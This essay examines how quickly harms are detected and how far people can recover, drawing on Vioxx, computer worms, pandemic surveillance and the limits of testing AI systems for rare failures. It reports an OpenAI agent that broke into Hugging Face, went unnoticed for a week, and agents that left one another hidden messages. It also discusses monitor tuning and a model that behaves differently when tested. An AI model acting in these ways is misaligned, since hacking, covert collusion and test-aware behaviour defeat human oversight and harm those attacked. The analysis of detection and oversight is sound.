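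They also calculate that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. To get that figure, they applied the rate from the placebo trial, 16 extra events per 1,000 patients, to everyone who took the drug. The true number was certainly large, but probably lower than this. Many people take painkillers only briefly, and the British records showed a raised risk only after three months of continuous use. Each month of delay added more victims, many of whom could not recover, though the harm did not keep doubling as a worm or an epidemic does, and it never threatened society's ability to recover.

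### How long do AI failures go unnoticed?

Measurements for AI are still sparse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines 36 AI incidents with verifiable public records and classes 19 (53%) as silent. Average detection times ranged from minutes or hours for infrastructure failures, which tend to set off standard error alerts, to months for the slowest type. The sample is small, and the slowest type includes only five incidents. The sample also contains only failures that somebody eventually found, so the true share of silent failures may well be higher.

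Companies can miss serious failures even on systems they run themselves. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up*, OpenAI's agents had also been leaving one another messages undetected for months.

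Outsiders usually learn of such failures later still. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) says that the main incident databases depend heavily on news stories, which favour dramatic or emotive cases over technical ones. It also considers the European Union's deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which range from 2 to 15 days, too slow. A harm that doubles every five days grows eightfold in 15 days. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes 24 hours instead, and notes that US nuclear plants must report within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. But the nuclear deadline is counted from when the plant discovers the incident. A similar rule for AI would tell the government sooner about failures a company had found, but would not shorten the time the company takes to find them.

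### The price of a sensitive alarm

Setting off the alarm on weaker evidence can speed up detection, but it also produces more alerts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that balancing sensitivity against the burden of frequent alerts may become harder as AI systems and the tools that monitor them grow.

A more sensitive monitor can slow detection if it raises more alarms than staff can check. Suppose a company scans a million AI sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. At one setting, its monitor flags 90 of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones, which is about 1,000 false alarms. A more sensitive setting flags 99 of the harmful sessions but also 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. Staff who can check 2,000 alarms a day keep up easily at the first setting. At the second, their backlog grows by about 8,000 alarms a day, and after a week a new alarm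 waits about four weeks before anyone checks it.

Drug regulators face the same problem. Moslemzadeh and colleagues knew which drug and which illnesses to examine, but a regulator in 2001 would have had to search through many combinations of the two. With the usual 95% confidence intervals, about 25 of every 1,000 harmless combinations would look dangerous by chance. Officials who had already investigated 20 of these false alarms might well have dismissed the result for Vioxx as another.

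The more harm a response does, the fewer false alarms are worth tolerating. If responding causes a loss of *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds *C*/*L*. A company that would lose $10,000 by pausing a service and $1 million in a real intrusion should pause it at any chance above 1%, even if almost every pause is unnecessary. Withdrawing a painkiller used by millions of people takes away their pain relief, so it needs stronger evidence. A regulator can act on weaker evidence if it has less drastic options, such as warning patients with heart disease or ordering a placebo trial.

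It also helps to agree on a *trigger*, a level or event that sets off a response, before anyone has a reason to argue about it. If the Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1999 to respond to any large excess of heart attacks by restricting sales until a placebo trial was complete, the naproxen theory would not have delayed action. But a trigger also applies when the innocent explanation is correct, and patients would then have lost a useful drug for no reason.

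Some precautions work even if nobody notices the harm. Chesney observes that SolarWinds' customers typically let Orion contact any address on the internet, without flagging unfamiliar ones. If they had limited it to an approved list, the backdoor probably couldn't have reached its controllers.

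## What do computer worms show about recovering from fast automated harm?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Each infected machine searches for others with the same flaw, so the number of infections can double repeatedly until few vulnerable machines remain. Worms are among the fastest harms ever measured, and society has recovered from all the famous ones, so advocates of resilience cite them as a success. How far the record supports this view depends on what stopped each worm.

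### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris released a 99-line worm onto the internet, then a research network of some 60,000 computers. The worm deleted nothing, but it kept copying itself until machines became extremely slow. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), the first reports came from several sites at 9 p.m., and by early morning the worm had reached thousands of computers.

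People quickly noticed that something was wrong but took longer to understand what it was. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, a chronology of the outbreak as seen from MIT, describes how staff at the Media Lab spotted odd processes after 10 p.m., took them for "a local runaway program", killed them and went out to dinner. By 3:10 a.m. the lab had shut off outside mail and posted a notice hoping that someone would find a cure and tell everyone without using email. At 3:34 a.m. Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted three useful precautions to a mailing list. The message took at least a day to reach MIT, or two days according to its routing stamps. Many sites had disconnected from the network, which kept the worm out but also slowed the spread of fixes.

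Programmers at Berkeley published a first repair before 6 a.m. on Thursday, and by Friday evening most sites were clean. The only permanent loss was working time, which a Harvard researcher valued at between $100,000 and $10 million. The same researcher asked users directly and put the number of infected computers at 1,000 to 3,000. The often-repeated figure of 6,000 is unreliable because it was extrapolated from an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's machines, which the MIT chronology calls "a pure guess".

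Experts told GAO that with a few changes the worm could have erased files, or altered them for weeks without anyone noticing. GAO recommended a single body to coordinate internet security. Agencies set up emergency response centres, but GAO later closed its recommendation as not implemented.

### Code Red and Slammer

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked the Code Red worm of July 2001 by counting the machines that tried to contact nonexistent computers on networks they were monitoring. The first version appeared on 12 July, and two researchers at the security company eEye had begun analyzing it by the next night. This version spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. On 19 July a corrected version infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. It stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed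 it to stop on the 20th of every month.

Restarting a machine removed Code Red, but without Microsoft's patch the machine could catch it again. News reports warned that the worm would return on 1 August. Even so, Moore and colleagues, who checked samples of the infected machines every day, found that the patched share grew by only about 1.5% a day in late July. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm had returned and infected roughly 275,000 addresses in a day. On 4 August an unrelated worm, CodeRedII, began using the same flaw to install a backdoor that gave outsiders full control of the machine. Restarting did not remove the backdoor, and the patch alone would not have either, so an owner who patched late might have wrongly thought the machine was safe.

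Slammer, which appeared on Saturday 25 January 2003, left no time for any of this. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, give or take a second. Code Red took about 37 minutes to double. At Slammer's early pace, the timing formula gives under a minute for 1,000 infected machines to become 75,000. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. Growth slowed after the first few minutes largely because the worm's own traffic clogged the connections it needed.

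Many network operators were blocking that traffic within an hour, which is fast for a human response. The filters cleared the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. The operators were also fortunate that Slammer used a channel that carried little essential traffic. If it had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm did.

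Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but the congestion it caused was enough to cancel flights. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003), a later article by the same team, also reports failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network and in the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The congestion also made the worm obvious. Moore, Paxson and colleagues warned in their first analysis that if Slammer had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

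### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes its effects on the National Health Service in England. The attack began in the morning, and NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. The health department had a plan but had never tested it locally. As a result, it was unclear who should lead, and some hospitals reported the attack to the local police. With email down, staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

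WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not counted as infected but reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution after central advice came too late.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, stopped the worm by accident that evening. He registered a web address that the worm was trying to contact, hoping to track the infection. When a new copy of WannaCry got an answer from that address, it shut down. "We didn't know that we'd stopped it," Hutchins later said, according to TechCentral. He describes the episode in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

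The off-switch did not recover files the worm had already locked. IBTimes UK reported at the time that victims without backups had no known way to get their data back except by paying, which might not work either. Hutchins warned that attackers could get round the fix by changing the address, and within three days a version with a new address was circulating. That version still had an off-switch, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes how the company's researchers registered the new address too.

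By 16 May only two hospitals were still sending emergency patients elsewhere. According to the National Audit Office, the NHS paid no ransom and believes nobody stole patient data. The remaining harm was mostly delayed care. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494. The estimate excludes family doctors' appointments because nobody collected those numbers.

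### NotPetya and Maersk

In June 2017 attackers hid another worm, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but paying could not bring the files back. Its best-known victim outside Ukraine was the Danish shipping company Maersk. Staff there saw the damage almost at once because their screens went black, but Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that they needed more than two hours to disconnect the company's worldwide network.

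Jim Hagemann Snabe, then Maersk's chairman, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Employees ran most of the business manually during that time. Maersk put the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk almost had to rebuild without its records of who could use which system. It had backups of many individual servers, but the roughly 150 machines that held these records were meant to back up one another. They were all connected, and NotPetya wiped every one it could reach. According to Greenberg, one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived. Wildavsky's condition for safe backups is that one part can fail without its backups failing too, and Maersk met it only because of that power cut.

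### What the advocates infer

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use worms to answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary restrictions. Worms were an entirely new kind of attack and did billions of dollars of damage. They argue that society responded without restricting access to computers or the internet. Companies paid people for reporting flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and got better at patching.

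They make a similar argument about software that automatically searches for flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. People came to use them mainly for defense, partly because defenders can examine their own systems more closely than an attacker can.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that for a brief period the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset", that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government action to improve security might plausibly have reduced the harm. They also acknowledge that attackers can use a technology without waiting for organisations to adopt it. The slow spread of AI through the economy that they forecast would therefore offer little protection here, and their argument depends on how well defenders prepare.

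The history supports them on the long-term result. Software makers improved their products, and the benefits of open computing were enormous. It is less clear that people learned to stop worms that were already spreading.

| Worm | When a fix became available | What ended the main outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Morris | During the outbreak | Repairs and disconnection over two days |
| Code Red | 23 days before the fast version | The worm's own timer |
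| Slammer | About six months before | Almost no vulnerable machines were left |
| WannaCry | About two months before | Accidental use of an off-switch |
| NotPetya | About three months before, but only partial | Victims disconnected, or the worm ran out of machines to reach |

Only the Morris worm clearly ended because defenders found a remedy and applied it across the network. In the later cases, a fix already existed but too few people had installed it. Before WannaCry, NHS Digital sent critical alerts in March and April 2017. It had also inspected 88 trusts, none of which passed, but it had no power to make them improve. Better patching would have prevented most of the damage, which supports one part of the resilience programme. But defences also have to be installed after they are invented. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as the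 places most exposed to AI-assisted attacks, and these are often the slowest to install defences.

Recovery was also easier because Morris, Code Red and Slammer left files largely intact. Restarting or repairing an infected machine was usually enough. Defenders can't take credit for this, because the people who wrote the worms either chose not to destroy files or had no interest in doing so. NotPetya is better evidence for advocates of resilience because it did destroy data, and Maersk was still running again within days. But the ships and cranes were undamaged, and so were the customers' own records of what they had sent. Recovery would have been far harder if an attack had hit all of these at once.

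The attackers' mistakes also helped. Code Red's first version kept retrying the same addresses, and Slammer's author made errors in the arithmetic that chose its targets. Once released, these worms could only follow their code. A capable AI agent directing an attack could see a countermeasure and try something else within minutes, whereas WannaCry's modified version took days to appear and still had an off-switch. Defenders can automate too, and Moore, Paxson and colleagues concluded in 2003 that defences against fast worms must work without waiting for a person. It is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and five outbreaks of human-written worms are too little evidence to decide.

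This history also doesn't show that restricting AI would be a mistake. Restricting computers would have affected almost everyone, while delaying the release of one model that is unusually good at finding flaws affects far fewer people and gives defenders time to fix those flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access might help in the short run, but they think openly available models will catch up within months. Code Red is a reason to value those months, because most owners of the computers it targeted did not install a patch in the 23 days they had.

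### Lost service and lost secrets

These recoveries consisted almost entirely of restoring service. A hospital that loses its booking system can rebuild it and rebook the patients. If someone copies the patients' psychiatric notes, the hospital can fix the security flaw and apologise, but it cannot make the notes private again. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and a company can reset its passwords, but a diagnosis or the name of an informant stays true after it is exposed, and the harm may last for the rest of the person's life.

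Theft is also harder to notice than disruption. People noticed each of the worms within hours because it crashed machines or demanded money. Moon reported that OpenAI took a week to notice that the agent that broke into Hugging Face had escaped. An automated system can do a lot in a week, though this intrusion was far less widespread than a worm. After such a break-in, companies can cut off access, replace passwords and keys, and rebuild machines they no longer trust, but they can't make confidential information secret again if the intruder has copied it.

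The same problem could arise on a much larger scale with cryptography, which protects banking, messages and software updates across the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. MacDonald (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption* that US security agencies had warned about current cryptography earlier that week.

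So far this is a favourable case for resilience. The companies found the problem before any known attack, told the government promptly, and already had a replacement to recommend. Both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. But Anthropic and OpenAI have also used nonproliferation, by restricting access to the findings, withholding their methods and strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They point out that laboratories outside America do such research too, so they evidently expect secrecy to give them time to make the repair, not to make it unnecessary.

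How much the repair can protect depends on what the weaknesses let an attacker do, which the companies have not made public. Some cryptography proves who sent a message or a software update. If it fails, people can issue new keys and stop trusting the old ones, although they may also have to remove false updates already installed. Other cryptography keeps messages secret, and a late repair cannot protect encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and can keep until there is a way to read them. The victim would probably not notice, because reading a stored copy leaves no trace on the system that sent it.

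Suppose a hospital sends records that must stay private for 30 years, and the weaknesses do let someone read them. If the hospital changes its cryptography in June 2027 instead of June 2030, it protects the records it sends in those three years, but not those an eavesdropper copied before the change.

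## Could an engineered pandemic be noticed and contained in time?

An epidemic usually gives people more time to respond than a computer worm does. But health officials at first have no vaccine or specific medicine for a new virus, so they depend on keeping infectious people away from everyone else. This works well against some diseases and hardly at all against others, largely because diseases differ in when patients become infectious.

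### When isolating the sick is enough

Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its *basic reproduction number*, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. An outbreak grows while each case infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks when the average falls below one.

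After the 2003 SARS outbreak, Fraser, Riley and colleagues studied when health workers can stop an outbreak just by isolating people with symptoms and tracing their contacts (*Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, 2004). They found that success depends as much on θ (theta) as on R0. θ is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never develop any.

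Suppose that everyone goes into perfect isolation as soon as symptoms begin. Each case still infects R0 × θ others beforehand. The outbreak dies out only if that number is below 1, so control requires

θ < 1/R0.

If a disease has an R0 of 3 and every patient isolates perfectly, the threshold for θ is one third. If θ is 0.1, each case infects 0.3 others, so 1,000 cases lead to 300 and then to 90. If θ is 0.4, each case infects 1.2 others, so the outbreak grows from 1,000 cases to 1,200 and then to 1,440.

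Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four diseases. The last column below is 1/θ.

| Disease | R0 | θ | Highest R0 that perfect isolation could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | Under 11% | At least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Up to 20% | At least 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | Under 21 | 30% to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Over 80% | Under 1.25 |

SARS was the easiest of the four to control. Patients were most infectious some days after they fell ill, so hospitals had time to isolate them. The disease killed at least 800 people, but health workers contained it without a vaccine. SARS-CoV-2, the related virus that causes COVID-19, killed millions. Many people passed it on before they felt ill, or without ever feeling ill. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests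 that this difference in timing may explain why SARS was much easier to control.

Isolation is never perfect. If it prevents a fraction *e* of the transmission that would follow symptoms, each case infects R0 × (1 − *e* + *e*θ) others. With R0 at 3 and θ at 0.1, each case infects 0.57 others when isolation is 90% effective and 0.975 when it is 75% effective, which is barely enough to keep the outbreak from growing. Delay has a similar effect, because a patient who waits two days before going to hospital can infect people in the meantime. Fraser and colleagues found delays of at least that length in Hong Kong throughout the SARS outbreak.

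Contact tracing can make up for some of this. Fraser and colleagues calculate that tracing can cut the remaining transmission by up to a factor of four when isolation is more than 90% effective. They doubted that tracing would be feasible for influenza, which people pass on within a few days. Early work on COVID-19 was also discouraging. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a simulation in which tracing and isolation stopped an outbreak with an R0 above 2.5 when less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms. Fraser's ideal threshold for an R0 of 2.5 is 40%, so a disease can be well below it and still escape containment.

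The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else, but a few events caused a large share of SARS cases. Officials who find and stop such events early can do better than the formula predicts.

### How late the first alarm comes

Nobody can isolate patients with a new disease until someone notices it. An infected person must fall ill and see a doctor, the doctor must suspect something unusual, and a laboratory must confirm it. Suppose this takes 30 days and infections double every five days. New infections would double six times, from ten a day to 640 a day, by the time the disease is confirmed. That could overwhelm contact tracers who would have coped at the beginning.

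Until then, the only people who isolate are those who stay at home because they feel ill, so most transmission happens before isolation, whatever the biology of the virus. When θ is low, officials can recover from a late start. SARS had already spread internationally, but isolation still made each round of cases smaller than the one before. When θ is high, noticing the disease early is less useful, because isolation alone would not stop it even if it began early.

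Jeff Kaufman, who helps lead the detection programme at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, described the worst case in a 2025 talk as a "stealth" pandemic, in which a disease spreads for a long time before anyone develops distinctive symptoms. The first people to fall seriously ill live far apart, and each of their doctors sees a single odd case. By the time doctors notice a cluster, a very large part of the population has caught it. HIV also spread silently, though much more slowly than an airborne virus could.

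### What surveillance can find

Health agencies can look for a virus in sewage without waiting for patients to seek care, because infected people shed its genetic material. Most wastewater programmes use PCR, a fast and sensitive test that finds only the pathogens it was designed to find. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle reveal a virus that nobody expected, but it costs more and takes longer than PCR.

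Metagenomic sequencing of sewage can be very sensitive. CIDRAP's *Detection of a single measles infection using untargeted ultra-deep metagenomic sequencing* describes finding measles in sewage from more than a million people around Chicago, apparently from one sick child. But researchers collected the sample on 14 September 2025 and didn't find the virus until 3 October, after the county health department had already confirmed the child's infection in September. An outbreak that doubled every five days would have grown about 14-fold in those 19 days.

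Researchers have since become faster. In a March update, SecureBio (2026) reported that its sewage-sequencing network had once gone from sample to warning in seven days, and had detected measles 21 times. SecureBio had not yet worked out how many measles cases the network missed. The OpenAI Foundation has since given SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut the usual time from sample to warning from 14 days to three. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows sevenfold in 14 days but only by about half in three.

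The cost of detecting a virus in sewage depends heavily on how early the warning must come. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sewage data from earlier studies with local infection rates to estimate the yearly cost of detecting a virus that behaves like SARS-CoV-2 at a single site (*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*).

| Method | Detection by the time 1% of people have caught it | Detection by the time 0.01% have caught it |
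|---|---|---|
| Sequencing everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Sequencing after enrichment for known respiratory viruses | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

The ranges are wide because sewers and laboratory methods differ. Enrichment is far cheaper, but the panel studied covers only about 40 known viruses. The lower costs therefore don't apply to detecting a virus unlike any of them, the case that most worries biosecurity planners.

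Travellers may be a better early sample than a whole city. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* (2025), Grimm proposes spending $44 million a year on nasal swabs at 20 US airports. He estimates that this would detect a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers, and that testing aircraft wastewater at six airports, for another $10 million, would detect it before it had infected 0.04%. Kaufman estimates that a system costing about $10 million a year could detect a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 has caught it, though he stresses the uncertainty. These figures come from simulations, since nobody has yet run such a system at full scale.

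If an outbreak is detected by the time one in 1,000 people has been infected, a country of 340 million could already have up to 340,000 infections, far too many for contact tracers. But if infections double every five days, that warning would still come more than two weeks earlier than detection at one in 100. Hospitals could use those weeks to prepare, vaccine developers could start sooner, and people could reduce their contacts before the peak. These steps could save many lives even if they didn't contain the outbreak.

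The US government is spending less on surveillance. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spent about $360 million a year on it from 2020 to 2025, enough for some 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population. Spending fell to $155 million in 2026, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027. Most of the programmes look for familiar diseases. Some have no connection to the local officials who would have to act on a warning, and at least some airport screening results don't routinely reach the nearest city.

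Adalja and colleagues note that a programme in Houston can sequence everything in a sewage sample for as little as $500. At that price, testing twice a week would cost about $52,000 a year for each sewer system, or $52 million for a thousand of them. The total would fit within even the reduced budget, but Adalja and colleagues don't say how small an outbreak the testing would catch. Judging by Grimm and colleagues' estimates, $52,000 would not be enough to detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at 1%, although sequencing prices have been falling.

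### What people could repair afterwards

Every epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect. If each case initially infects three others on average (an R0 of 3), new infections start to fall once two thirds of the population is immune (1 − 1/R0). Without a vaccine or other controls, a country of ten million people would reach that point after about 6.7 million infections. A disease that kills 1% of those it infects would by then have caused about 67,000 deaths, and one that kills 20% more than 1.3 million. The spread is limited in both cases, but the harm may still be more than a society can repair.

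Past pandemics give advocates of resilience some support. The 1918 influenza killed up to 100 million people, by the estimate Grimm cites, yet governments, schools and businesses recovered. After a pandemic, employers can hire again, hospitals can work through their waiting lists, and children can make up some of the lessons they missed. But deaths can't be undone, and some survivors never regain their health. The virus may also remain in circulation permanently. SARS-CoV-2 is still circulating, although SARS stopped after 2003.

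Recovery also depends on having people available to carry it out. After WannaCry, the NHS had healthy staff to restore its computers and rebook appointments. In a severe pandemic, illness or fear could keep nurses, water engineers and delivery drivers at home. If enough of them stayed away, people could die for lack of clean water or ordinary medical care. Natural pandemics are an imperfect guide to this risk because an attacker may intend to do more damage than a natural outbreak would.

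A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that people will have to "accept some bio-insecurities" and manage the risks instead of trying to eliminate them. That is sensible for an outbreak that health workers could contain, as they did with SARS, but much harder to accept for a disease that spreads before symptoms appear and kills a large share of the people it infects, because the first failure of prevention could kill millions of people.

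### Does AI make an attack more likely?

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment it reports, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks relevant to work with viruses. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the usual biological safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

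AI made no clear difference to the main result, but with only nine successes the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The people with AI usually got further before they stopped. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

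On computer-based tasks, AI helped far more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. SecureBio has found that the leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested on questions in that expert's own field.

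These results are compatible because someone can know what to do without having the manual skill to do it. The laboratory trial suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle in the summer of 2025. It is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now, and it does not settle how much AI helps someone who already has laboratory training.

Reports of actual use are harder to interpret. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. The company did not take these cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but it concluded that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get round its access controls. It acknowledged that their intentions are hard to judge, since the same research can serve medicine.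 The paper also reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, which gives informed opinion and not a measurement of the risk. In that survey, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years.

The evidence as a whole suggests that AI is making the danger worse, though nobody can yet say by how much. Governments should improve their defences even without a precise figure, since better defences would also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

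### Defences outside the AI model

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. They argue that governments can intervene at those points without strong controls on AI development. They recommend defences such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps in these safeguards. The laboratory trial gives their argument some support, since a lack of practical skill stopped most of the participants.

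Screening and control of materials act before an outbreak begins, so they don't depend on noticing one early. They also restrict access, but to materials instead of AI models. Even advocates of resilience therefore rely heavily on prevention for the worst biological attacks. That is reasonable, but it means their answer depends on how well the screening works.

Screening of DNA orders currently has large gaps. *AI Bioweapons* (Miller, 2026) reports that 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled a test order from researchers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a shift in the United States from voluntary industry practice toward executive and legislative action, with support from both parties and from industry. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel efforts. But according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, US screening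 requirements still don't cover the whole private market. A determined buyer needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen.

Cleaner indoor air can also protect people after an attack has begun but before anyone knows about the virus. Filters and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or disable airborne viruses whether or not a laboratory has identified them. In Fraser and colleagues' approximation, the doubling time is proportional to 1/(R0 − 1). Suppose again that R0 is 3 and infections double every five days. If cleaner air prevented a third of infections, each case would infect two others and the doubling time would rise to ten days. After 30 days of unnoticed spread, new infections would have grown eightfold instead of 64-fold.

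Cleaner air alone would have to prevent more than two thirds of infections to stop this outbreak, which would be hard to achieve through ventilation. It could do more alongside other measures. In the earlier example with θ at 0.4, each case still infected 1.2 others even with perfect isolation. Preventing 20% of those remaining infections would reduce that to 0.96, just enough for the outbreak to shrink. Cleaner air helps only against diseases that spread through the air, and only in buildings that already have the equipment. People also infect one another at home, where improvements would probably be hardest to organise.

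Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, protect people only while they wear them. Few people will wear one all day without a warning, so for most of the public, respirators depend on detection. A hospital or power company can buy them in advance so essential staff can keep working from the day the warning comes. Vaccines and targeted medicines depend on detection even more, because scientists must identify the pathogen before they can develop or choose one.

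Governments have done little to develop physical defences against pandemics. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* argues that air filtration, ultraviolet light and better respirators could be much more cost-effective than drugs, but that none of the US government's advanced research programmes is responsible for them. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, warn that physical defences can't expand as quickly as AI improves. A company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, while a school district may need years to replace its ventilation.

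Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming", which they blame on slow policymaking that requires many agencies to cooperate. The cuts to surveillance suggest that one of the most important defences is getting weaker in the United States. Air filters still in a warehouse would not protect anyone in the first month of a pandemic, just as the Code Red patch did not protect most owners, who had not installed it.

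## Can testing find AI failures that occur only under rare conditions?

A *latent failure* is a fault that appears only under conditions that testing did not reach. It may leave no evidence until those conditions arise, whereas a computer worm or an epidemic leaves more evidence as it grows. Testers can miss a latent failure even if the system conceals nothing, because they ran too few trials or the wrong ones. A model that behaved differently whenever it detected a test would be even harder to check.

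### What a clean test record rules out

If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

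If an AI system passes 10,000 tests, its failure rate could still be 0.03%. At 100 million uses a day, that would mean up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, and 10,000 tests are too few to tell. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

Published safety tests are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never showed a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 trials. By the rule of three, it could still misbehave as often as about once in 930 trials.

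All these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of a system's 100 million daily uses involve handwritten forms and the system fails on a tenth of those, but the testers used only typed forms. The system could pass any number of these tests and still fail 100,000 times a day, more than three times the supposed limit. The tests must also be independent. A company that runs 100 prompts 100 times each learns little about the millions of other prompts that customers will send.

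### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a period without failures should reassure someone who knows nothing else about a program. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they calculate, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

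*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

If a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and about a one-in-a-million chance of running a billion. Engineers usually know more than this, such as how well the makers' earlier products worked. But Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence adds only modest confidence unless it is very strong.

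Repairing faults as they appear also gives diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the common faults first. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so the test record from before the repair no longer fully applies. Retraining an AI model changes far more than a typical software repair does, so its old test results are even weaker evidence.

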